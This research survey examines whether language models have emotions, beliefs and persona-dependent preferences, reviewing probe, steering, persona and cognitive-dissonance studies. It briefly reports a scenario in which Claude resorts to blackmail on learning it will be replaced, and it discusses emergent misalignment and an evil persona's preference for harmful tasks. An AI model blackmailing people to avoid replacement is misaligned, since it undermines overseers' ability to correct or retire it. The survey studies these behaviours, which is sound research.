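It is also unclear whether the direction represents valence. If it measured how good an outcome was, its reading should not depend on how the model learned of the outcome. Li and colleagues tested this by announcing the model's score change after every wind in some runs. A direction derived from announced outcomes ranked good outcomes above bad ones 83% of the time in other announced runs, but only 58% in unannounced runs (chance is 50%). When they edited finished transcripts to swap a good announcement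 for a bad one, the readings after the wind reversed. Swapping the sentence that reported the model's landing position had little effect.

Li and colleagues describe this as a question of construct validity. A measure of valence should give the same result however an outcome is reported, ignore irrelevant differences, relate to future rewards as the theory predicts, and matter to the model's ordinary behaviour. Their direction passed the first test in all the models they tried, but it did not clearly pass the others before the maze training. Human feelings also depend on expectations, since a loss can hurt less when it is expected. The results therefore rule out the direction being a simple measure of outcomes, but it might still represent something like hope or disappointment.

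Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence that the "desperate" vector matters in ordinary use. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, its readings tended to be higher where Claude used blackmail more often, and steering away from the vector stopped the blackmail. However, steering can do more than cancel the vector's usual rise. Suppose the reading normally rises from 0 to 2 when Claude learns that another system will replace it. Holding the reading at 0 would test whether the rise causes blackmail, but pushing it to −5 might prevent blackmail that had another cause.

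The same problem affects research on preferences. Williams cites an experiment by Gilg and colleagues in which steering along one direction controlled which of two tasks a model chose, but removing that direction left its ordinary choices almost unchanged.

### The same emotion can have different effects

The effect of an emotion also depends on how the researcher produces it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared steering with prompts that told the model to simulate an emotion. In one task, Qwen3 4B chose between a certain gain *S* and a gamble that paid *G* with probability *p*. They modelled its chance of gambling as

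Pr(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ(pG − S) + b))

where *b* is a general willingness to gamble and τ measures how strongly the choice depends on the average gain.

Suppose the options are a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, so gambling gains $5 more on average. With τ = 1 and *b* = 0, the model would gamble over 99% of the time. If fear lowered *b* to −4, it would gamble 73% of the time and still respond to better odds. If fear also reduced τ to 0, it would gamble about 2% of the time however good the odds were.

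Prompted fear looked like the last case, since the model almost never gambled. Steering towards fear made the model more cautious but left it responsive to the odds, which is closer to how fear affects people. The steering effects were also smaller and less reliable. Sadness had opposite effects under the two methods. It makes people less likely to avoid gambles with unknown odds, and steering did the same to the model, but prompting made the model slightly more likely to avoid them.

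The model's written reasoning suggests why the methods differ. With a prompted emotion, the model reasoned neutrally about how to act it out, while steering gave the reasoning itself an emotional tone. Prompted fear may therefore work through a belief about what the user wants, whereas steering acts more directly on the model's decisions. When the model did not reason before answering, steering mainly changed the style of its answers on many of the tasks.

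In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 8B along three dimensions of emotion (valence, intensity and sense of control). Its performance in reasoning, safety and multi-step tasks did not simply rise or fall as the steering became stronger. An experiment that tests only one strength could therefore show improvement, decline or no change, which could help explain the mixed results in this area, including the finding that emotional sentences in prompts barely affect accuracy.

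Two models can also have similar emotion vectors but behave differently, as Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B did in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*. Qwen gave way to insistent users far more often, but Llama was better at following instructions about format, such as writing exactly three sentences (0.85 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The relations between emotions were about as similar in these two models as in other pairs in the study, so one could not have predicted either difference from them.

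The study covered only one pair of models, and neither test involved refusing harmful requests. It also did not check whether an insistent user evoked the same emotion in both models or whether that emotion affected their answers.

Post-training can change when an emotion occurs without changing the emotion vectors much. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to compare Claude before and after post-training. After post-training, readings taken just before Claude replied were higher for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lower for "playful" and "enthusiastic". Despite this general shift towards gloomier states, Claude's preferences among the 64 activities stayed mostly the same, except that it liked the unsafe and misaligned ones less.

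### Do different measures of wellbeing agree?

Ren and colleagues (2026) used several measures to study what they call functional pleasure and pain in language models. According to Williams, they gave models transcripts of conversations, formatted as though the model had taken part in them. They then asked the model which of two conversations had made it "more happy / less sad", and separately asked it to rate from 1 to 7 how happy a single conversation had made it.

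They fitted the comparisons with a Thurstonian model, which represents how much a language model likes each experience as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the curves are independent, the probability that it prefers experience *i* to experience *j* is

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For instance, if the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the model should prefer the first experience 84% of the time. The comparisons fitted this scheme reasonably well, especially in larger models, so the answers were not arbitrary.

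Ratings and comparisons correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.47 / 0.8, or about 0.59. That is low for two measures of the same thing, particularly when both rely on the model's answers about happiness and the conversations ranged from creative collaboration to abuse. The coarse rating scale may explain part of the disagreement, since it would give many different conversations the same score. Agreement was higher in more capable models, so the average understates it for the most capable ones.

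*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) describes further problems with numeric ratings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and answer so they would not affect the rest of the conversation. They also measured each state with a probe. The ratings for happiness, interest and focus tended to rise over a conversation, while the probe readings fell.

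Asking the model to rate its feelings changed the readings of its internal state. Just before the model gave its rating, they were typically 3.1 standard deviations from where they would have been after the user's next ordinary message. A question about the length of the model's last answer had an equally large effect, so the change was not caused by the model considering its feelings. The ratings reflected the state after the question more than the state before it. Where ratings and readings were positively related, readings taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0% for readings taken before it.

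The ratings depended partly on the emotional directions. Steering along a direction moved the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, happiness ratings followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness. The researchers built the probes by telling models to act out states such as happiness and boredom, so the probes may measure acting. But if the ratings accurately described a model's state during the conversation, they should still have been more closely related to the earlier readings.

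Behaviour provides evidence that does not depend on how a model describes itself. Ren and colleagues let models end a conversation by calling a function, and models tended to use it more often in the kinds of conversation they rated as less happy. This relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that training could produce the relationship without any feeling. If a model learns that a topic is inappropriate, it may both end conversations about it and say that they made it sad.

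The same doubt applies to most of this evidence, because a preference, a judgement that something is bad or a portrayal of a sad character could produce the same answers as a negative feeling. In the tripartite model's terms, the measures do not separate affect from belief. Ren and colleagues also trained probes that predicted which experience a model would prefer almost as accurately as the Thurstonian model (82.9% against 84.6%), but they did not steer along the directions they found. Williams suggests steering along them while keeping the conversation the same, to see whether the model ends it sooner. Also asking the model whether the topic is appropriate would help show whether its judgement had changed too.

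## When a model takes on a persona, do its preferences and beliefs change together?

A persona prompt changes the character a model speaks as, but not the model's parameters. A model told to play Charles Darwin still contains everything it learned about modern biology. Researchers can therefore use personas to test whether the components of an attitude change together, by changing the character and checking whether preferences, beliefs or both change. The character's own words are weak evidence, since models told to be agreeable described themselves as agreeable without becoming detectably more sycophantic. Two studies from 2026 examined activations instead, one for beliefs and one for preferences.

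### One author, many characters

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, in which post-training refines the Assistant, one of many characters the language model can already simulate. Each post-training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like, because it favours the kinds of character who would have written the example's reply.

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in general. Someone who hides security flaws in a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a model to do this shifts it towards malicious characters. If the user asks for insecure code, the same reply is evidence only that the writer follows instructions, and training on it does not make the model broadly misaligned.

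If preferences and beliefs both belong to the character, they should change together in what the character says and does. But the character's beliefs may differ from its author's. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have written the mistake deliberately or may believe it. Likewise, a model that defends Victorian science as Darwin may believe what it writes or may only be portraying Darwin's beliefs, and its text would look the same either way.

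Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Claude was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text in other voices too, and a new persona may not replace them completely.

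### What a model playing Darwin represents as true

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers had Claude write 240 false statements, 120 that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would probably have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because all the statements are false, their truth cannot explain a difference in results between the two sets.

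The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then rescaled its readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. For example, if false statements average −3 on the original scale and true ones average 5, a reading of −1 becomes (−1 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.25.

They also ran two behavioural tests. In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply, responded "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

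The researchers induced the personas in several ways. One was a prompt describing the character's era, manner and knowledge. Another method began the conversation with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without naming them. A third fine-tuned the model on 300 replies written in character. Character training, a more thorough method, taught the model to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers produced emergent misalignment by training the model on bad medical advice, and tested the resulting model on a different set of false claims.

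| Method | Change in truth reading | Claims defended | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting the model to adopt a persona convinced the judges of its identity, and it answered every question about its name, era and occupation in character. But its beliefs changed little, and it defended fewer false claims than it did after fine-tuning. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, prompting raised the readings for claims the persona would believe by only 0.033 relative to claims the persona would reject.

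The changes in truth readings in the table are not fully comparable. For fine-tuning and emergent misalignment, the table gives the rise in readings of false statements in layer 56. For character training, it gives the difference between the rise for believed falsehoods and the rise for rejected ones in layer 30. In layer 56, this difference is 0.201 for character training and close to zero for fine-tuning. Character training therefore changed the readings more than fine-tuning did, but it is unclear how far it fell short of emergent misalignment.

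The 0.28 for emergent misalignment is an average over two kinds of statement, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The 56% covers 13 kinds, including simple errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The model often defended these errors when challenged, although their truth readings rose by only 0.01. Its training seems to have made it defend even claims it still represented as false, so the challenge test does not measure belief alone.

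Some of these statements were also evaluations, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader. Readings rose by 0.27 for praise of this kind and by 0.29 for denials of documented atrocities, so the change also affected factual claims. Readings for statements endorsing violence rose by only 0.03. Emergent misalignment may therefore change what a model represents as historical fact more than what it represents as morally acceptable.

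### The persona's false beliefs still scored higher

Prompting did not leave the truth readings untouched. The table shows how a persona prompt changed them in layer 30 of Llama, before rescaling.

| Statement | Average change |
|---|---|
| True, and the persona would accept it | −1.61 |
| False, but the persona would believe it | −0.91 |
| False, and the persona would reject it | −1.88 |

All the readings fell, perhaps because the prompt changed the format of the text. But they fell by 0.97 less for claims the persona would believe than for claims it would reject. The readings are log-odds, so this difference multiplies the odds that a believed claim is true, relative to a rejected one, by about 2.6. If the probe originally gave two claims the same chance of being true, and the prompt left the rejected one at 10%, the believed one would be at about 23%. The shift is noticeable, but the probe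 would still classify both claims as false.

In Llama, the effect is only partly specific to the persona. The gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was 0.88 with 32 facts about the right person's life, and 0.67 with facts from the other personas' lives. Facts about almost any historical figure may make Llama treat outdated ideas as more plausible. In Qwen, only facts about the right person widened the gap.

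Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that distinguished, with 95% accuracy, claims the persona would believe from claims it would reject. It was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), as we would expect if the model tracked the persona's opinions separately from the facts, like an author writing a character. However, the direction might only detect ideas that sound like the mistakes of an earlier period.

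The challenge test provides clearer evidence that the model keeps the two apart. After fine-tuning, the models defended 65% of the true claims their characters would have accepted, but only 14% of the false ones. The characters would have considered both kinds of claim true, so a model that fully shared Darwin's beliefs would have no reason to defend one kind so much more often. The Darwin prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, which could explain why the model sometimes gives way, but not why it does so much more often on false claims.

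Character training went further towards changing those beliefs. It raised the readings of the persona's false beliefs and also lowered the readings of modern truths that people of the period would have rejected. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. However, the size of the measured change depended on the probe. In layer 56, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was 0.201 with a probe retrained on each new model and about 0.04 with the original probe. Most of this difference seems to come from how the readings were scaled, because the original direction with a new scale gave a gap of 0.39.

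### A vector for preferences

To study preferences, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and let them choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, maths problems and requests for help with something harmful. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility μ for each task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts utility from the activations *h* at the end of the task:

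μ̂ = *w · h* + *b*

The direction *w* is the preference vector. On new tasks, Gemma's predicted utilities correlated at 0.87 with the utilities estimated from its choices. The correlation was still 0.83 for topics that the researchers had left out when fitting the vector.

A regression could achieve this by detecting what a task is about rather than how much the model likes it. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. For instance, when they told the model "you adore cheese", readings rose for tasks about cheese. Across many such prompts, changes in the readings correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices on the relevant tasks. They also gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence to add or remove an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the reading rose most for the matching task out of 50.

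One of their tests used an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and added replies that did what the user asked. When Gemma played the Assistant, readings at the end of the harmful replies were 4.52 lower on average than at the end of the harmless ones. When Gemma played Kross, they were 1.15 higher.

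The reversal was only partial, since Kross's leaning towards harm was about a quarter as strong as the Assistant's leaning against it. Part of the change may come from the wording of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues fitted a second regression to the output of a separate program that represents the meaning of texts. That regression's harmful-minus-benign difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, a substantial change but not a reversal. The preference vector's difference changed sign only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both points, it only shrank towards zero.

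### Do personas share the preference vector?

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector worked for personas other than the Assistant, using Kross and five others, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. For all six, the vector predicted the persona's choices better than the Assistant's own preferences did, which it should not do if it represented only what the Assistant likes. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but at +0.24 with the vector's readings while Gemma played Kross.

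A correlation of 0.24 is still low, and other results suggest that each persona partly has its own representation. The researchers fitted a vector to each persona and applied it while the model played a different one. Among the six non-Assistant personas, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona used to fit the vector, but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. The predictions showed no special pull towards the Assistant, although the coin-flip test might have led one to expect it. After accounting for both personas, what remained of the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's.

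Steering gave a stronger result. In Gemma, the researchers added the Assistant's preference vector to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. Switching which task had the vector added and which had it subtracted moved the average chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% across the six personas. Steering could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one. If the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, strengthening the vector should have made Kross choose the harmful task.

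It is less clear whether the vector works for personas created by training. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, and the Assistant's vector barely correlated with the sadist's preferences (−0.10). But in Llama 3.1 8B, a vector fitted to the ordinary model predicted the preferences of 11 trained characters better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. Steering also had little effect in Qwen, even though the vector predicted Qwen's choices more accurately than Gemma's.

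The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones. For statements that both models could reliably judge, Gilg and colleagues found that the average readings for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When they told Gemma it was a compulsive liar, the difference became −1.84. A model has to keep track of the truth to lie consistently, so the vector probably does not represent truth itself. A better explanation is that it represents how well a statement suits the current persona, and that the Assistant prefers true statements. This could also explain some of the overlap between "good" and "true" that other researchers found in models speaking as the Assistant. However, the regression based only on the text also reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so the model's evaluation may not be the whole cause.

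### What a combined experiment would need

Together, the two studies suggest that prompted personas change a model's evaluations more than what it represents as true. A prompt reversed Gemma's probe readings for harmful and harmless tasks, while Llama's readings for a persona's false beliefs rose only relative to other falsehoods. But the studies used different models, personas and probes, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

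The prompts also differed in how directly they described what was being measured. The Kross prompt lists activities he wants to help with, such as writing threats and planning sabotage. The Darwin prompt describes what he knows and says he has never heard of DNA, but it doesn't mention the aether. A prompt that listed Darwin's mistaken beliefs might have changed the truth readings more.

The studies also differ in where the researchers took their readings. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly put each statement in the user's message, where Gilg and colleagues found no reversal for harmful tasks. Sturgeon and colleagues report that putting the statements in the model's own reply made no significant difference, so position probably does not explain the whole contrast. Truth readings may also be less stable in other settings. Gilg and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and others in which apparent representations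 of factuality changed during a conversation to fit the model's role.

A single experiment could vary preferences and beliefs independently in the same model. The four characters below would allow this, since many doctors in 1840 thought bad air caused cholera.

| Character | Wants to | Thinks bad air causes cholera |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor today | Cure people | No |
| Poisoner today | Harm people | No |
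| Doctor in 1840 | Cure people | Yes |
| Poisoner in 1840 | Harm people | Yes |

The prompts would have to be equally explicit about what each character wants and believes. Researchers would apply a truth probe and a preference vector at the same points in the conversation, and record which tasks the model chose and which claims it defended. If preferences and beliefs are separable, the results should show a double dissociation, in which replacing the doctor with the poisoner changes only the preference readings and moving either character to 1840 changes only the truth readings.

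Researchers would need a common scale to compare the sizes of the two effects. One option is to measure how far each reading moves towards full adoption of the character. For preferences, full adoption would be the difference in utility implied by the character's choices. For beliefs, it would be the average truth reading of true statements that the character also accepts. A persona that moved the preference reading 60% of the way and the truth reading 10% of the way would have changed the model's preferences more than its beliefs.

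### Personas can act outside the measured directions

A small change along a probe's direction does not prove that a persona had a small effect. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, their study of empathy in replies to people seeking support. They divided empathy into emotional reactions, interpretations of the person's situation, and questions that invite the person to say more, and used an automatic classifier to score each from 0 to 2. The first two roughly correspond to affect and belief, since emotional reactions express concern and interpretations show an understanding of the facts.

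For each part, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for replies that lacked it from the average for replies that had it. The cosine between the directions for emotional reactions and interpretations ranged from −0.25 to −0.32 in three small models, so steering towards one should push slightly against the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards emotional reactions raised their score by 0.08 but lowered the score for interpretations by more, 0.15, so the two were only partly separable.

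Persona prompts had large effects on the scores. Telling Llama to be a cynical person lowered emotional reactions by 0.55 and interpretations by 0.33. Telling it to be an engineer lowered emotional reactions by 0.18 but raised interpretations by 0.21. Other models did not show this split consistently. Yet the three empathy directions together accounted for only about 3% of the squared change in activations that the personas caused.

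That percentage is not very surprising, because a persona also changes vocabulary, style and subject matter, and three random directions out of about 4,000 would capture less than 0.1%. A comparison with steering is more informative. In Llama and Mistral, steering changed both the emotional-reaction scores and the readings along the matching direction, while many personas changed the scores with little movement along it. Personas must therefore be able to change expressed empathy in some other way. They might also change beliefs in a way that a truth probe misses, so it is worth using behavioural tests as well.

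### The story can matter more than the persona

A persona's preferences may also depend on the task. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) wrote three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. In each game, the model could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played the games with ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough", in 1,890 sessions.

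The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the detective story. In the medical and detective stories, the favoured action was associated with lower success in two of the three models, so good strategy doesn't fully explain these choices.

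Personas still explained up to 64% of the variation within a story, but their effects rarely carried over to other stories. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one story identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The size of this contrast depends on the stories and personas chosen. All ten personas represented learning styles, and a persona who wanted the investigation to fail would probably have behaved differently in every story. The study also measured ways of working, which are not necessarily preferences. Even so, it shows that a persona's behaviour in one setting can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

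The personas that did carry over tended to have descriptions that pointed to a particular action. For example, a persona who "prefers learning through conversation" talked more than the others in every story. When Wang and colleagues replaced such words with more abstract ones that kept the psychological meaning, the persona's consistency across stories fell by 95%. This matters for the comparison between Kross and Darwin because the Kross prompt names the harmful activities he enjoys. Gilg and colleagues' reversal would be better evidence of a general change in evaluation if it also occurred with a prompt that described Kross only as cruel.

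## Does changing one component change the others?

A persona prompt can change many things about a model at once. Another way to test whether feelings, beliefs and behaviour are separable is to change one and see whether the others change too. Researchers have come close to this by having a model write one-sided essays and by training models on brief reactions or a warmer tone.

### When behaviour changes an attitude

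People sometimes change their attitudes to fit what they have already done. The best-known explanation is psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict and are therefore motivated to remove the conflict. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone who strongly dislikes the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. Since they cannot undo the meal, they can remove the conflict by deciding that the meat industry is not so bad.

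In the usual experiment, students write arguments for something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and instructs the others to write. Students who were instructed can explain what they wrote by the instruction, so in theory they should feel less dissonance and change their attitudes less.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. The reminder did make students feel freer to refuse (6.5 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale). But their attitudes after writing were almost the same as those of students who had no choice (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Students who argued against their own view did differ in attitude from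 students who wrote about something neutral. Arguing against their own view therefore seems to change people's attitudes, but it is doubtful that choice matters.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay on another subject. They then told it to disregard the essay and give its true perceptions of Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision, each on a seven-point scale. In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay.

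The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind and would find the other kind more useful. The table shows the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
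|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays was 1.76 when the model was told which essay to write and 2.32 when it was offered a choice. Offering a choice increased the gap by about a third, but most of the gap appeared without it. Better essays do not seem to explain the increase. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

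Lehr and colleagues measured these effects against the variation between conversations with a single model, so it is misleading to say, as they do, that the effects are far larger than in experiments on people. People probably disagree about Putin much more than GPT-4o's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so the same shift in points would look smaller in a human experiment.

The four ratings also mix components of an attitude. The view that Putin is a good leader is an evaluation, but the view that he has managed the economy effectively is closer to a factual belief. The averages cannot show whether the essay changed one component more than the other.

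### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so a favourable essay may simply make favourable ratings more likely. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) tested this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* by repeating the first Putin study in three formats. In each, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings shifted in the direction of the essay in every case.

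GPT-4o rated Putin differently even when it had only read an essay, which is a serious problem for the claim that its behaviour changed its attitude. However, people can also be persuaded by reading, and this does not show that writing has no effect of its own. A useful test would compare whether writing an essay moves the ratings further than reading the same one. Cummins and colleagues also repeated only the first study, so they did not test the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny attributing sentience to GPT-4o and say that new data refute the critique.

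The effect of choice suggests that GPT-4o did more than match the essay's tone. Lehr and colleagues interpret the effect as a functional counterpart of a human sense of self, though not as evidence of consciousness. A simpler explanation follows from the persona selection model, in which a reply is evidence about the character who would write it. Praise written freely is better evidence that the writer likes Putin than praise written under orders.

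Suppose GPT-4o initially gives its character a 20% chance of being an admirer of Putin, and that an admirer who was free to refuse would write a favourable essay about him 90% of the time, and a critic 45% of the time. If the character freely writes one, the probability that it is an admirer rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45), or about 33%. If both an admirer and a critic would obey an order to write the essay, the probability stays at 20% after an ordered essay. This resembles Bem's view that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, but it requires only a prediction about a character.

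GPT-4o may also have learned the expected result from its training data. The offer of a choice was worded much like the instructions in published dissonance experiments, and GPT-4o showed the textbook effect of choice that the 39 laboratories did not find in people. Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by inserting the same prewritten essay as the model's previous reply, after an order in some conversations and an offer of choice in others. If the ratings still differed, nothing that happened while the model was writing could be the cause.

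Two studies offer some evidence from other models and settings. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) found that several models contradicted themselves and rationalised at length when prompted about dissonance. That resembles how people defend inconsistent behaviour, but it does not show that an attitude changed. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes language-model agents with decision procedures based on three psychological theories, including Festinger's and Bem's. A minimal agent, included for comparison, showed no attitude change in any condition. The effect in GPT-4o may therefore depend on the model or on how researchers set up the conversation.

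Writing the essay did not change GPT-4o's parameters, and a new conversation would start without the essay. Training can make a lasting change, so it is a better test of whether changing one part of an attitude changes the others.

### Training on reactions

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its predictions on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. Such a belief is also an evaluation, so it is close to an attitude towards oneself.

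Wu and colleagues studied three negative beliefs about oneself (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their positive opposites. They wrote questions that asked for an immediate reaction to an everyday event, such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o answered each question as someone who held each belief in turn, which gave about 343 short replies per belief. The replies almost never named the belief. They then trained six versions of each of ten open models (1.7 to 70 billion parameters), one version per belief.

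To test the trained models, clinicians wrote a questionnaire with 96 situations. Each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. The models did not write anything. Wu and colleagues scored each reply *r* in a context *c* as

score(r | c) = (1 / |r|) Σ log p(rₜ | c, r₍<ₜ₎)

This is the average log-probability that the model gave to the reply's tokens, where |r| is the number of tokens. Averaging prevents long replies from scoring badly just because they are long. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

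The main analysis covered five levels of Beck's model that were absent from the training questions. Before training, a given belief accounted for an average of 16.7% of choices, or one in six. Training on a belief raised its share by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the language model. The table shows the range of increases across the ten language models at each level.

| Level | What the questions ask about | Increase in percentage points |
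|---|---|---|
| Core beliefs | What the person is like | 19 to 32 |
| Intermediate beliefs | The person's rules for living | 19 to 31 |
| Coping | What the person does | 8 to 22 |
| Attention and memory | What the person notices or remembers | 8 to 21 |
| Attribution | Why an event happened | 10 to 24 |

The result is less informative about feelings because the training mixed them with thoughts. Some training questions could elicit emotions, and about a third of the replies contained emotion words, so Wu and colleagues left the emotion level out of the main analysis. The result therefore cannot show that feelings alone changed the models' beliefs.

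### One belief, or general negativity?

Training on "incapable" might have made a model more negative about everything. Wu and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicts how training changes the log of each reply's relative probability:

change = 0.18V + 0.36B + 0.17O

Here V is 1 if the reply has the same valence as the trained belief and −1 if it does not. B is 1 if the reply expresses the trained belief, and O is 1 if it expresses that belief's direct opposite. Each is 0 otherwise. For a model trained on "incapable", the formula gives the following values, apart from a constant shared by all six replies.

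| Reply expresses | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Incapable | 0.54 |
| Worthless or unlovable | 0.18 |
| Capable | −0.01 |
| Worthy or lovable | −0.18 |

The models became both more negative in general and more inclined towards the trained belief, and the two effects were about equally large. The coefficient for the specific belief is twice the one for valence, but V changes by 2 between negative and positive replies. Valence therefore separates "worthless" from "worthy" by 0.36, the same amount by which the specific belief separates "incapable" from "worthless". "Unlovable" was an exception, since training on it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

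Another possibility is that any training on first-person replies would have had this effect. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on unemotional replies to the same events. In all three, each version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral version did. This was true even for "worthy", which neutral training had also made 14 to 24 points more common.

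The models might also have chosen replies because the wording resembled their training text. None of the questionnaire's replies appeared in the training data, and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. Similar wording did affect Llama 3.1 8B. Its choices of the trained belief rose by 39 points on the third of questions where the wording of the replies most favoured that belief, but they still rose by 15 points on the third where the wording favoured it least. When Wu and colleagues added measures of similarity in meaning to the regression, the coefficient for the specific belief remained clearly positive, at 0.51.

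By contrast, when a prompt described a persona with the belief, the same control reduced the coefficient from 0.28 to 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.15). The models' choices no longer showed a clear preference for the specific belief beyond what similar wording and general valence explained. This is probably because the persona description named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measured, so the models could choose matching replies without extending the belief to anything new.

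Training may have done little more than this. A model that had become more likely to produce "incapable"-sounding sentences in any context would also choose them at every level of the questionnaire. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23 to 6 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They take this to mean that the belief had become largely independent of the situation, but the questionnaire alone cannot distinguish such a belief from a general tendency to produce these sentences.

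### When a model stops saying what it knows

Tests of behaviour provide better evidence, because a habit of speech would not obviously affect them. Wu and colleagues gave the models 817 multiple-choice factual questions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The table shows the average probability that the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model gave to "I don't know" on questions both answered correctly without that option.

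| Model | Incapable | Capable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (three training runs) | 10% to 13% | 3% to 4% | 2.7 to 3.5 |
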